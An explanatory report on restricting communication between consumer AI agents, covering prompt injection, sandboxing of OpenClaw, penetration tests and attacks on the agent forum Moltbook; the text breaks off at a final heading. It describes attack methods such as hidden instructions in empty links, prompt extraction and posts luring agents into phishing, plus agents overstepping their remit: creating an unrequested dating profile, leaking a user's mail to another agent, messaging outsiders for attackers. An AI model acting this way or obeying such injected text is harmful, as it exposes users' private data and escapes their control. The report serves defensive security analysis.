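# Whether to restrict communication between consumer AI agents

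## How consumer AI agents communicate, and what could be limited

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it plan, use tools and act over many steps for a user. Consumer agents are those people use for private purposes, such as answering mail, booking a restaurant or selling a car. In September 2026 Meta and OpenAI each launched one that keeps working after its user closes the app, and people can also run free agent programs on their own machines. An agent that handles its user's messages will sooner or later read something that another person's agent wrote. The companies that supply agents, the operators of sites where agents meet, and lawmakers now face the practical question of whether to limit such exchanges, and how.

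A chatbot helps to draft an email, while an agent finds the relevant information, writes the email and sends it (Bhatia, 2026, *I've been using an AI agent for a month*). *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, describes an agent as running in a loop. The model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and starts again. Ordinary software, called the harness, turns the model's output into actions and the results into new input. The user's request, a calendar entry and a stranger's email therefore all reach the model in the same way, as input.

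### A dinner by email

Suppose Marta tells her agent to arrange dinner with Joel next week, somewhere with good vegetarian food. The model first plans to find a free evening. The harness retrieves Marta's appointments from her calendar, and the model picks Tuesday and Thursday as free evenings. The agent then emails Joel to propose both evenings and a restaurant, perhaps after Marta approves the message.

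Joel also has an agent, from a different company, and he lets it read and answer his mail. When Marta's message arrives, the harness of Joel's agent copies the text into the model's input, next to Joel's standing instructions. The agent checks his calendar, sees that he is away on Tuesday, and replies that Thursday would suit him but he would rather eat nearer home. That reply arrives in Marta's inbox and becomes input for her agent. The agents continue exchanging messages this way until both calendars hold the same entry.

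The two agents never connected to each other directly. Each dealt only with a mailbox, and neither needed to detect that the other was software. This was still agent-to-agent communication, which only means that one agent's output becomes the other's input. The dinner would therefore go ahead even if a company switched off every channel designed for agents.

### Channels and products

A channel is the medium that carries such an exchange. A few channels exist specifically for agents. Protocols such as Agent2Agent define a common format that lets one firm's agent find another's and give it a task. *Moltbook, the viral social media site for AI bots* (Nolan, 2026) describes Moltbook as a Reddit-like forum where agents post while people watch. On agent marketplaces, agents buy and sell for their users.

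The other channels, which people built for each other, are email, text messages, workplace chat, telephone calls, shared documents and ordinary web pages. Shared documents and web pages are the hardest to recognize as communication, because the writer may not know that any agent will read the text, and an agent may read it months later. For example, an agent that posts a restaurant review is communicating with any agent that later reads it while looking for a table.

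The main consumer products differ in which of these channels they open. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) reported that Meta announced Muse on 8 September 2026. Muse runs on a dedicated virtual machine, an isolated computer in Meta's cloud, which Meta (2026) describes as "contained so no one else's agent can reach it". Muse can send email, fill out forms and negotiate for its user, and the user can choose to let it read their mail. If they do, a stranger's agent can send Muse a message by email, however well Meta has isolated the computer.

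OpenAI's Dots followed three weeks later. Each Dot works on its own computer in the cloud, with a browser and plugins for over 4,000 apps, and its user can reach it through ChatGPT, Slack or Microsoft Teams (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Since late October, users have also been able to text their Dot (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI now lets you text your Dot agent*). All of these channels connect a person to their own agent. Voorhees (2026), in *OpenAI's Dots*, wished for a Dot that could carry messages between teams of Dots, but at the time of his review each user could have only one. Other people's agents come into contact with a Dot indirectly, through the apps its user has connected.

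Google's Gemini Spark is another of these hosted products. *Your AI agent will run your errands* (MK, 2026) lists it among the agents that read email and shop for their users, so it can communicate with other agents indirectly by the same two routes, the inbox and the web page. Instinct, a start-up's agent, communicates by telephone, calling restaurants and other businesses (Constantin, 2026, *Instinct raised $1B at $10B for an AI agent that rings restaurants*). If an automated system answers the restaurant's phone, two agents are talking to each other aloud.

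OpenClaw and Hermes Agent differ in that no company has to host them. Both are open-source software that a user can run at home or on a cheap rented server, connect to messaging apps, calendar, email and files, and then, in MK's account, largely leave to work alone. OpenClaw also has the clearest record of meeting strangers' agents on a platform built for that purpose, since it powers many of the accounts on Moltbook. How open a product's channels are thus depends heavily on who runs it, since Meta can close a channel for every Muse user at once but nobody can do so for every copy of OpenClaw.

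### When an exchange is uncontrolled

Communication between agents is uncontrolled when no responsible party has authorised it, can observe it or can stop it. The responsible party might be the user, the provider (the company or project that supplies the agent) or the platform (the site or service where agents from different providers interact).

Authorisation is a matter of degree. Marta asked her agent to email Joel, so she clearly authorised her side of the exchange. Joel gave his agent general permission to answer mail, and it is harder to argue that he agreed to an exchange in which it reveals when he will be away from home. OpenAI advises users of its ChatGPT agent to enable only the apps that the current task needs, and to avoid open-ended prompts such as "Check my email and handle everything". A user who follows that advice has made at least some decision about whom the agent will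 deal with.

In the dinner case, Marta and Joel can both read the whole thread in their mailboxes, but neither can see which private files the other's agent consulted before replying. Providers can show customers what their own agents did, as Muse does by giving its user a complete trail of what it has done and plans to do. That helps only if somebody reads it, and two agents could exchange dozens of emails before either user checks their phone.

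Stopping an exchange means cutting it off early enough to affect the outcome. Joel can disconnect his mailbox from his agent at any time, but he cannot recall an email already sent.

The dinner narrowly passes all three tests. Two agents that people run at home might instead leave each other comments on a neglected web page after their users have lost interest. Neither user asked for the exchange, and no one is reading the page. Both users could in principle stop it, but they have no reason to because they do not know about it. Most real cases fall between these two, and the test that a case fails is a fair guide to the restriction it needs.

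Who sets the rules for each agent matters as much as the medium. Reid and colleagues sort deployments by the minimum governance that the agents share. Where one party governs every agent, it can inspect and change the whole system. Voorhees had roughly this control when his Dot handed large projects to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Where agents with different owners meet on a forum or marketplace, the operator can impose common rules, and each owner gives up some control. Where nobody sets common rules, as when Marta's and Joel's agents email each other, each side can restrain only its own agent.

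The Australian framework addresses organisations and does not directly analyse exchanges between two consumers. Its main observation, that parties who share less governance are less able to apply the available controls alone, still applies. Consumer products also fit the framework awkwardly because they can combine a shared provider with users whose interests differ. If Marta and Joel both used Dots, OpenAI would supply both agents and could restrict them, but the two users would still have separate secrets and interests.

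### Prompt injection and the lethal trifecta

The main security objection to letting agents read each other's messages is prompt injection. This is text written so that an agent reading it will treat it as an instruction. Sophos' *Inside the lethal trifecta* describes an indirect form, in which an attacker plants the instruction in an email, web page or document that the agent reads on behalf of a trusted user. The agent then carries out the instruction with that user's privileges, and the user never sees the attack. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that takes a password reset code from Gmail and sends it to a malicious website.

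A human secretary would notice that such a line in a letter came from the wrong person, but language models are bad at this. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison's explanation that models cannot reliably weigh instructions by their origin because everything is joined into one sequence of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. That sequence contains both Joel's instructions and Marta's email. The harness can mark where one ends and the other begins, but nothing guarantees that the model will act on the mark.

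How much damage an injected instruction can do depends on what data the agent can access and where it can send it. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal a user's data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate with the outside world. The attacker uses the untrusted content to give the agent instructions and the outgoing channel to receive the private data, so removing any one of the three prevents the theft.

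Joel's agent has all three parts of the trifecta. It reads his calendar and mail, takes in messages from outside, and sends replies. It needs each part in some form, because it can't arrange a dinner without seeing his appointments, reading the invitation and answering it. The same is true of nearly any errand in which an agent uses what it knows about its user to correspond with others. The trifecta therefore bears directly on communication between agents, and simply removing one part tends to leave the agent unable to do the errand.

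One way to limit agents is the Agents Rule of Two, a guideline cited by Sophos, which says an agent should do no more than two of the following three things: process untrusted inputs, access sensitive systems, and change anything outside itself. Joel could follow it by giving his agent only a list of his free evenings instead of his full calendar and mailbox, or by sending every reply himself. Sophos concedes that the rule conflicts with what people want from agents, which is to read their data, understand the outside context and take action.

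The safe course is for an agent to treat another agent's message as untrusted content, as it would a random web page, whoever appears to have sent it. Even if Marta is honest, her agent has been reading restaurant sites, reviews and other people's emails, any of which might have carried an injected instruction that her agent can pass on in what it writes to Joel. The account may also not be Marta's. A receiving agent that has only the text cannot tell whether either has happened.

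A filter also can't remove everything that looks like a request, because requests are the main content of the exchange. "Please confirm Thursday" and "please forward his last bank statement" have the same grammar and differ in whether they fall within the task Joel had in mind.

### The kinds of restriction

The table lists the restrictions that companies and lawmakers can choose from. In the third column, "Protocol" means the people who design and maintain a protocol.

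| Restriction | What it acts on | Who can apply it | In the dinner example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox | The files, credentials and network addresses an agent can reach | User, provider | Marta's agent can open her calendar but not her bank account |
| Rate limit | The number of messages or requests in a given time | User, provider, platform, protocol | Joel's agent sends no more than ten replies an hour |
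| Identity check | The link between an agent and a provider or responsible person | Provider, platform, protocol | Joel's agent replies once it has verified whose agent is writing |
| Filter | The content of incoming or outgoing messages | User, provider, platform | Software holds back a reply that contains a password |
| Allowlist | The counterparties and addresses an agent may deal with | User, provider, platform | Joel's agent answers only people in his address book |
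| Logging | The record that remains afterwards | User, provider, platform, protocol | Joel can look up what his agent read before it replied |
| Human approval | The moment before an action takes effect | User, provider | Marta confirms each email before it goes out |
| Outright ban | A whole channel, or a whole class of agents | Provider, platform, state | Joel's mail service refuses to let any agent connect |
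| Legal duty | The companies and people behind the agents | State | Marta's agent has to disclose that it is not a person |

A state can also make most of the measures in the other rows legal duties, such as by requiring providers to keep logs. The European Union already imposes one such duty. Since 2 August 2026, according to Constantin, its rules have required systems that phone businesses, as Instinct does, to say that they are not human.

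Providers have the most options because they can act at several points inside the product. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from an industry body of AI developers, sorts security practices by whether they apply to the model itself, the guardrails and architecture around it, the harness, or the tools. Muse combines several restrictions. Its virtual machine is a sandbox, and a separate agent called the Sentinel must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse also asks its user before it emails or buys anything, and its activity trail serves as a log. This is how Meta describes the design, but Forkast relays reports from internal testing that Muse had trouble with guardrail bypasses, including an incident that exposed photos.

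Human approval is the most familiar of these restrictions and probably the easiest to overrate. Anthropic found that users approved roughly 93% of the permission prompts they saw. Most of those requests may have been harmless, so the figure alone does not prove carelessness. But Anthropic also observed that users paid less attention to each prompt as they saw more of them, and it has since put most of its effort into containment, which means limiting what an agent is able to do. If arranging a dinner took six emails, Marta would see six prompts, and she might no longer be reading carefully by the fifth, which could be the one that matters.

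Filters and allowlists vary considerably in strength. *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (Microsoft, 2026) argues that most working agents rely on either a defensive instruction to the model or a hand-made allowlist, and that both can fail without anyone noticing. Microsoft was introducing its own alternative, which labels every piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and keeps track of those labels as the agent works. A provider could then use ordinary code to stop the agent from sending private content in response to an untrusted message, however the model had interpreted the request.

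People hold three broad positions on how to use these tools. Some would block communication between consumer agents and strangers' agents by default, and allow it only through particular channels that a user or provider has deliberately opened. Others would let agents of different providers deal with each other freely, provided that the platform or protocol between them enforces shared rules, such as identity checks and logging. A third group would rely on existing law. They think the rules on fraud, privacy, contract and computer misuse already bind the people and companies behind the agents, and that the channels need no special limits.

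## OpenClaw: sandboxing an agent that runs on the user's own machine

People run OpenClaw on their own machines and message it through an app such as WhatsApp or Telegram. SiliconANGLE's *OpenClaw just gave everyone version 2.0 and it comes with major updates* (2026) likens it to a digital secretary that organizes an inbox, manages a calendar or writes code. The Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version in November 2025, and interest grew quickly in late January 2026. Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026) reported over 85,000 stars on GitHub, a site where developers share code, after about a week. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) reports that the count had reached 366,200 by May. Stars are bookmarks, so these figures show interest rather than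 the number of users. Steinberger has since joined OpenAI, and a non-profit foundation looks after the code.

OpenClaw's central part is the gateway, a program that runs continuously on the user's machine and maintains the connections to messaging apps. It passes each incoming message to the model, and OpenClaw then runs whatever tools the model requests. By default, those tools run directly on the user's computer. *The trust boundary*, a page in OpenClaw's documentation, describes the default product as an assistant for "one trusted operator", whose commands run without requiring approval.

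In *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems*, Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw's code as it stood in February and found that the agent typically has the same privileges as the person who started it. It can open that person's files, control a browser and run other programs. It can also edit its own code and settings, so a prompt injection could in theory make it turn off its protections. The Cloud Security Alliance found that OpenClaw kept login tokens and service keys unencrypted in ordinary files, so an attacker who could read the disk could take over the connected accounts.

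### What each limit does

Suppose Joel, whose agent arranged the dinner with Marta, runs OpenClaw at home and decides to sandbox it. OpenClaw's *Sandboxing* describes three modes: off, which is the default; one that sandboxes every conversation except his main chat; and one that sandboxes everything. In a sandboxed conversation, OpenClaw runs the agent's commands and file operations inside a container, a walled-off environment on the same computer.

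The first change is that, by default, the agent sees a separate workspace inside the container instead of Joel's home folder. He can add folders one at a time, either read-only or writable, but OpenClaw blocks certain locations that usually hold keys. If a stranger's message tells the agent to find Joel's tax return and send it off, the agent's file tools can't reach it unless Joel has added the folder it's in.

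Credentials work in a similar way. Commands in the container do not inherit the keys that programs on the host can use, so Joel has to supply each one that a task needs. He might supply the key to his calendar but not the one to his bank.

OpenClaw's standard container also has no network connection. An outgoing allowlist is a milder restriction that lets the agent reach only approved sites, such as a restaurant booking site. IronClaw, a security-focused rewrite of OpenClaw, applies such a list to its tools. Nvidia's NemoClaw, which runs a whole OpenClaw installation in a container, filters all outgoing traffic by policy.

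Finally, Joel can allow or forbid individual tools for each agent. OpenClaw checks this tool policy before the sandbox rules, so turning on the sandbox never restores a tool he has forbidden. However, a setting for "elevated" tools lets chosen commands run outside the container.

Most of these limits do little to stop agents talking to each other, because the gateway stays outside the sandbox. Joel's agent could run in a container with no network connection and still receive a WhatsApp message from Marta's agent and answer it. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) warns that outside content can still manipulate a sandboxed agent into misusing anything it has permission to access. The table separates the two effects, and its last row adds a control that belongs to the gateway rather than the sandbox.

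| Limit | Effect on exchanges with other agents | Effect once a bad message has arrived |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted view of files | None | The agent cannot read or change files outside its workspace |
| Separate credentials | Little, unless the missing key opens a mail or forum account | The agent cannot enter accounts whose keys it lacks |
| Outgoing allowlist | Blocks unlisted websites and forums, but not the gateway's messaging apps | The agent cannot send stolen data to an unlisted address |
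| Tool policy | Can remove the tool that sends messages | Removes other risky actions, such as running commands |
| Gateway's list of permitted senders | Blocks messages from strangers | None, if a permitted sender passed the bad message on |

The outgoing allowlist matters most for communication that the user never planned. In February 2026 a computer science student found that his OpenClaw agent had made him a profile on MoltMatch, an experimental dating site for agents, and was screening possible matches. He had told the agent to explore and connect to platforms for agents, such as the forum Moltbook, but had not told it to look for dates. An allowlist that included Moltbook but not MoltMatch would have let the agent use the forum and kept it off the dating site, while restricting its access to his files would not have prevented the profile.

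### What remained exposed in tests

Pirch and colleagues tested how well such limits hold. They assume an attacker may fool the language model at any time, so they treat it as an untrusted user of a computer and check whether the software around it still enforces the rules. They tried 16 attacks on OpenClaw, IronClaw, NemoClaw and Nanobot, which has a deliberately small code base. Some attacks came from a person who could message the agent, and others from a malicious skill, an add-on that teaches the agent a new task.

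The researchers started each attack from a clean copy of a virtual machine. A monitor in the operating system recorded whether the forbidden event had happened, so they did not have to trust the agent's reply. They counted an attack as successful if it worked in any of three tries. They kept the recommended default settings wherever they could, reasoning that typical users do too. For Nanobot, they turned on the sandbox, following its instructions.

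| Agent | Design | Successful sandbox attacks (of 5) | Messaged an outsider on an attacker's request | All successful attacks (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many functions, sandbox off by default | 5 | Yes | 16 |
| IronClaw | Tools run in separate sandboxes with an address allowlist | 1 | Yes | 7 (4 did not apply) |
| Nanobot | Core of under 6,000 lines, sandbox turned on | 0 | Yes | 7 (1 did not apply) |
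| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a container, with network filtering | 1 | Yes | 11 |

The sandbox attacks tried to rewrite the agent's code, change its settings, or extract its hidden instructions, environment variables and stored credentials. Sandboxing stopped nearly all of them. The two that got through exploited small mistakes, one in how IronClaw protected its configuration and one that exposed NemoClaw's hidden instructions. This is good evidence that sandboxes protect the computer itself.

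Two communication attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a user told the agent a secret, and a second user of the same agent asked for it and got it. In the other, the attacker asked the agent to write to a third person, and it did. NemoClaw's network filter blocked the attempt to fetch an arbitrary web page, but the agent still sent the unwanted message because the filter has to let the agent's messaging channel through.

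Pirch and colleagues attribute the leak between users to the agents putting data from different tools and different people into one shared context, whereas an operating system gives each program its own memory. They propose giving each person a separate session and workspace, and giving each tool call only the data it needs. They also suggest a message filter that covers every channel and limits which accounts the agent may contact in a messaging app. None of the four agents had any protection against either attack.

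The OpenClaw score does not represent the risk to every user, for two reasons. First, the project promises protection for one trusted operator, so it was not built to prevent leaks between users, although families and group chats share it anyway. Second, the model matters more than the headline result suggests. The main test used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. When the researchers repeated the attacks on OpenClaw with GPT-5.5, only 5 of the 16 worked, and the unwanted message was not among them. However, they had not adapted the attacks to GPT-5.5, which still sent the message in IronClaw. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* (2026) similarly found that OpenClaw's unaided defences held in 17% to 83% of 47 attack scenarios, depending on the model. A user who switches to a cheaper model may therefore lose protection without changing any security settings.

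There is little research on this side of the problem. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers from 2023 to 2025. About two thirds dealt with what an agent reads, mainly prompt injection and similar tricks, while under 5% dealt with what the agent then does, including misusing tools and escaping from a sandbox.

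### What the penetration testers recommend

Companies' own agents have had the same weaknesses. In 2025, Eykholt and colleagues at IBM Research broke into two proprietary systems. One was an assistant that reads bug reports on GitHub and proposes fixes. Its developers relied on a person to approve each report before the assistant acted on it. The researchers hid instructions inside an empty link, which appears as blank space on the page but stays in the raw text that the assistant reads. The person approving the report could therefore miss the attack even after reading all the visible text.

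The developers had also restricted the assistant to an allowlist of commands. Two of those commands could start other programs, and the testers used them to run whatever they liked. Nothing limited outgoing traffic, so they could then connect to their own server, and they reached stored copies of other customers' code. An allowlist for outgoing traffic would have blocked that connection even after the command allowlist had failed.

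To address these failures, they recommend that developers treat anything an agent runs as untrusted, give it an account with few permissions, and let it contact only explicitly authorised addresses. Access to a tool should depend on the current task, whose request the agent is handling and how sensitive the data is. A fixed role such as "assistant" is too coarse, since outside text can influence what the assistant does next. They also want software to check what enters and leaves the agent, and logs to record the agent's steps and their effects on the computer.

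The advice on access applies to agents that ask each other for help. If a second agent uses its full permissions to carry out every request, the limits on the first agent do little to restrict what it can get done.

### One household's agents

*Agent-to-Agent Communications*, a set of notes by the owner of a home system, describes this failure. The notes cover only one household, but they are unusually specific. Ten agents share a single OpenClaw gateway. The main agent handles the owner's private messages and could read the owner's email. Other agents, with fewer permissions, chat with family members and groups.

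One of these restricted agents sent a request to the main agent, which already had access to the owner's mail. The main agent ran the command that read the mail, and the private contents ended up in the restricted agent's conversation. Sandboxing the restricted agent would probably have made no difference, since the request went through the gateway and the main agent read the mail.

OpenClaw's setting for messaging between agents has an on-off switch and a list of the agents that may use the feature. If the switch had been off, or the restricted agent had not been on the list, the request would not have reached the main agent. The owner turned messaging off after the incident, but later turned it back on so that restricted agents could relay requests again, and added other controls.

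Restricted agents can now run only listed commands, cannot use the email tools, and cannot start a new agent that inherits the main agent's permissions. OpenClaw also labels each message with the agent that sent it, and the owner reports that agents cannot forge this label. The notes' conclusion that two hard barriers now block the original path seems too generous, because both barriers apply to the restricted agents, while in the incident the main agent opened the mail. A written instruction never to share private email with the other agents is most of what keeps the main agent from doing so again, and a language model may fail to follow it.

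The owner ran eight tests in March 2026, and all passed. Three tried to get email or bank details, or to have a command run, through the main agent. Each time the restricted agent refused to pass the request on, so the tests didn't show whether the main agent would have refused. The owner accepts that some risk remains but rates it low, partly because a family member could always text the owner and ask. Leaving the restricted agents off the list would remove the path, but the family would lose the relayed requests, which they evidently found useful. Sending family requests to an agent without email access would be a compromise.

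### What the limits cost

Setting up the sandbox will by itself put many people off. Someone who installs OpenClaw the usual way has to build the container image by pasting in a block of commands, and sandboxed tasks fail until they do. The standard image lacks Node, a program that some skills need. Installing extra software inside the container also fails, because by default the container has no network access and its system files are read-only. The documented fix for installing software during set-up is to allow network access, make the system files writable and run the installation as the administrator. A user who does this to get one skill working loses much of the sandbox's protection. Building a custom image keeps the protections but takes more technical expertise.

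Fine-grained rules can also be hard to configure correctly. Eykholt and colleagues note that OpenClaw's allowlists apply at several levels, from the whole installation down to a single tool, and that complicated rules determine which one takes precedence. An automatic audit can miss the resulting mistakes because the policy is valid but does not match what the user meant.

The functions lost to sandboxing are harder to quantify, and the evidence about them is much weaker than the evidence about what sandboxes prevent. IronClaw did well partly because it had fewer features to attack, which Pirch and colleagues say is why some attacks did not apply. They did not measure how many ordinary tasks each agent could still finish, or how much slower it became. *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand* also leaves the trade-off between security and usefulness to later work.

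In the same study, approval prompts before risky actions, combined with OpenClaw's existing protections, stopped up to 91.5% of the attacks. But the study left testing with real human operators to future work, and the result depends on the person being attentive. That is doubtful because Anthropic found that users approve nearly every prompt, and the hidden link in the IBM test would have fooled even an attentive person. Approval prompts also make tasks wait. In the household system, an unlisted command triggers a Telegram message to the owner, and OpenClaw refuses the command if the owner doesn't answer, so a task that starts at night may fail.

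A sandbox can reduce the number of permission prompts, since a command that can do little harm needs less checking. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a mode that runs sandboxed commands without asking and uses the usual permission check for commands that can't run in the sandbox. Fewer interruptions are probably the best reason to give an ordinary user for taking the trouble to set up a sandbox.

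### Who can make users switch it on

A company that hosts an agent, as Meta hosts Muse, can make these decisions for its customers. A company can also keep some control over software that runs on a customer's own computer. Anthropic, for example, lets an organization enforce a choice of sandbox for Claude Code across its staff. By default, though, if the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code shows a warning and continues without one, unless an administrator has configured it to stop.

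Nobody has that power over OpenClaw. Its licence lets anyone copy and change the code, so a user can reverse any default, keep an old version or delete a check. The foundation can only influence people who install its releases and keep the default settings.

That may still be a large group. Pirch and colleagues argue that software should be secure without expert configuration. A sandbox that is on by default would protect people who never open the settings, even if others could turn it off. The practical objection is that a sandbox needs container software that many home users lack, and a newcomer whose first skill fails to install may turn the protection off and never turn it back on. The guide for non-technical users warns against disabling sandboxing for convenience.

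OpenClaw's maintainers have so far kept the sandbox optional and improved other protections. Version 2.0, released at the end of August 2026, hides credentials from the chat history and from the model, can confine file access to a workspace, and cancels an approval when an automated task changes its behaviour. TechSpot reported that sandboxing remained off by default. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* states that versions from spring 2026 onward sandbox commands automatically if the necessary software is present, which conflicts with the project's own documentation. A reader who relied on the guide could wrongly believe that commands were sandboxed. It is safer to check with the OpenClaw command that prints the sandbox settings actually in force.

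The project has also fixed flaws as researchers reported them, and it began screening skills for malware after attackers uploaded malicious ones. *ASTELD* (2026), a framework for classifying agents, describes these measures as mainly reactive because they close known routes of attack but leave the underlying design in place. Other developers have gone further in separate products. NanoClaw, for example, gives each agent its own container, with access only to what the user has explicitly added. These alternatives help only the people who choose them. In May 2026, IronClaw and NemoClaw each had at most about a twentieth as many stars as OpenClaw, though both were newer.

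One OpenClaw maintainer wrote that the project was far too dangerous for people who do not know how to use a command line. Sophos called it a research project that people can run safely only in a disposable sandbox with no access to sensitive data, and Joel's agent could not arrange the dinner under those restrictions.

Bans work where someone other than the user controls the computer. In March 2026 the Chinese government moved to restrict OpenClaw at state agencies, state-owned companies and banks, and told them not to run it on office machines. At the same time, local governments in several Chinese technology centres were announcing support for businesses built around it. An employer can similarly block the program on work laptops. But LeMagIT's *Meilleures pratiques de sécurité OpenClaw pour les RSSI* advises security chiefs that staff may adopt it with or without their approval, and focuses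 on making its use safer. A workplace ban also doesn't cover an employee's home computer, which may hold some of the same passwords.

A self-hosted agent still depends on other people's services to reach anyone. Its messages pass through a mail provider, a messaging company or a forum. Those operators can slow or refuse the messages without access to the user's machine, provided they can tell that an agent is sending them.

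## Moltbook: rate limits and identity checks on a forum for agents

Many self-hosted agents visited Moltbook, so its operator could impose limits on them that OpenClaw's maintainers could not. In the forum's first weeks, the operator tried posting limits, restrictions on new accounts, a one-agent-per-person rule and a test meant to keep humans out. The posts were public, and several groups of researchers collected them and measured the effects of the restrictions.

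### From launch to sale

Matt Schlicht launched Moltbook on 28 January 2026. He said he had written none of its code himself and had directed an AI to produce it. To sign up an agent, its owner gave it Moltbook's skill, a file of instructions for using the site. The agent registered with a single request, and the owner then claimed it by confirming an email address and posting on X.

The skill also made the agent return to Moltbook regularly. OpenClaw has a scheduler, the heartbeat, which runs a list of recurring tasks. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) describes how each agent added a task to download a checklist from Moltbook's server and follow it. The steps were to look at its feed and, optionally, to comment or post. The task ran about every four hours at first, and every 30 minutes from 5 February. On the shorter schedule, an agent could read strangers'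 posts 48 times a day without its owner asking it to.

*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports more than 150,000 registrations within 72 hours, and Fortune (2026) cites the site's own figure of over 1.6 million by 5 February.

The site's database soon showed that those numbers meant little. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the cloud security company Wiz, describes how its researchers found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every visitor's browser. Such a key is safe if the database has rules about which records each visitor may read or change, but Moltbook's had none. The key gave access to 35,000 email addresses, login tokens for 1.5 million agents, and 4,060 private conversations between agents, some of which contained keys to unrelated services.

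Visitors could also change the site's content, which the researchers proved by editing a live post. An attacker could have rewritten a popular post that thousands of agents were about to read. The site's team closed the last security hole a little over three hours after Wiz's first message. Moltbook went offline for about 44 hours, and every owner then had to log their agent in again.

The database listed only about 17,000 owners, an average of 88 agents each. Nothing stopped a person from registering agents in a loop. The site also had no way to distinguish an agent from a human with a script, as Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote in a post that Fortune (2026) quoted.

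Meta announced on 10 March that it was buying Moltbook, according to an Associated Press report in Fortune, *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it's acquiring Moltbook* (2026). By then most of the early agents had stopped posting. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that, of the 53,809 agents that had posted or commented at least five times, 92.7% had stopped before the last two days of the study, which ended on 9 March. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) found tens of thousands of accounts that lasted less than two weeks and only hundreds that lasted three months or more.

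Moltbook was still online in December 2026, under Meta's ownership. In June it claimed on its front page to have about 2.9 million registered agents, about 207,000 of them with a verified owner. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia et al., 2026, revised in October) put the number of active agents at about 185,000.

### Who wrote the posts

Moltbook became famous for screenshots of agents founding a religion, discussing their own consciousness and drafting manifestos against humanity. Li tested whether agents had come up with such posts on their own. An agent that posts only when its heartbeat wakes it should leave fairly even gaps between posts, while occasional prompts from a person make the gaps uneven. For each of 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps by their mean. Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as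 human-influenced.

By this measure, 15.3% of the accounts were autonomous and 54.8% human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six viral episodes, none of which started with a clearly autonomous agent. A few operators produced much of the volume. Four accounts, acting within fractions of a second of each other, wrote 32% of all comments.

We cannot tell from the timing test how many posts people wrote. *Autoreflection* (2026) objects that an agent may post at odd times because another agent mentioned it, because it retried a failed request, or because its owner closed the laptop. Zerhoudi and colleagues found irregular timing in 99 of the 100 busiest agents that were still active, but the typical gap between their actions was under four minutes, and often under one, so nobody was typing them. Li's 54.8% therefore probably includes people dictating posts, people running scripts,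 and agents on unreliable machines.

Regular timing is not conclusive either, because an owner can tell an OpenClaw agent to publish an exact text and can schedule such posts at even intervals. The share of Moltbook posts that agents wrote without specific direction remains unknown, though Li's tracing of the viral posts is good reason to doubt the most dramatic screenshots.

The agents hardly talked to each other, which is a bigger problem for the claims that they organised themselves. Zerhoudi and colleagues analysed 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. Of the authors whose posts drew comments, 91.4% never commented in their own threads, and in 85.6% of threads no comment received a reply. Only 3.3% of the pairs they examined interacted in both directions, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms.

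Garcia and colleagues did find that the forum resembled human ones statistically. For example, a few accounts and posts got most of the attention, and interest in a post faded with time. But a forum can have these patterns without much conversation, so the two studies do not conflict.

Much of what looked like collective behaviour came from the checklist. It had a step for commenting but none for upvoting, and agents commented constantly while 97.3% of comments received no upvote. After the site's operator redesigned the checklist around 1 March, daily posts fell by 48%. These comparisons of the weeks before and after a change have no control group, but they fit how the software works. The operator could steer many other people's agents by editing one file, and the sale gave that power to Meta.

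### Attacks on other agents

*When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) examined 228,684 posts by more than 39,500 accounts from the site's first seventeen days. A language model first sorted the posts into benign and harmful, then sorted the harmful ones by type. Experts checked a sample of about 400 posts and refined the model's instructions. A security specialist reviewed the posts in the most serious category.

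Overall, 18.28% of the posts were harmful. Most of those, 12.88% of all posts, were "manipulative", a category that included love-bombing and hostility to humans and that the researchers warn may be too broad. Another 3.7% were toxic, meaning insults and harassment. Explicitly malicious posts, such as attempts to collect passwords or to get agents to install untrusted skills, made up 1.48%, or 3,378 posts. That is the better figure for the security risk, and it is still high for an agent that checks the site every half hour. The malicious posts appeared among ordinary discussions of trading and automation, so an owner could not avoid them by keeping an agent out of a few bad communities.

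Other security firms described similar activity without measuring how common it was. SecurityWeek's *Security Analysis of Moltbook Agent Network* reports that Permiso, an identity security company, found agents whose operators had told them to attack other agents with prompt injections. Some tried to make the targeted agents delete their own accounts, and others promoted financial schemes. Zenity Labs' *Agent-to-Agent Exploitation in the Wild* documented posts that used emotional stories to draw agents towards instructions for moving cryptocurrency. Some agents recognised the trick and warned others in the comments. Zenity could not tell whether any of the attacks worked.

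Zenity then ran an experiment, described in *Turning Moltbook Into a Global Botnet Map*. Its researchers published posts that encouraged agents to open a harmless link, and in under a week they recorded visits from over 1,000 internet addresses in more than 70 countries. The experiment shows that a stranger's post could get many people's agents to take an action their owners had not asked for. It does not show that the same agents would have handed over a password, and the number of addresses only approximates the number of agents. In trial runs, agents mostly ignored crude injections and responded better to posts that read like normal discussion, which would also be the hardest to catch with a filter.

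### What the limits did

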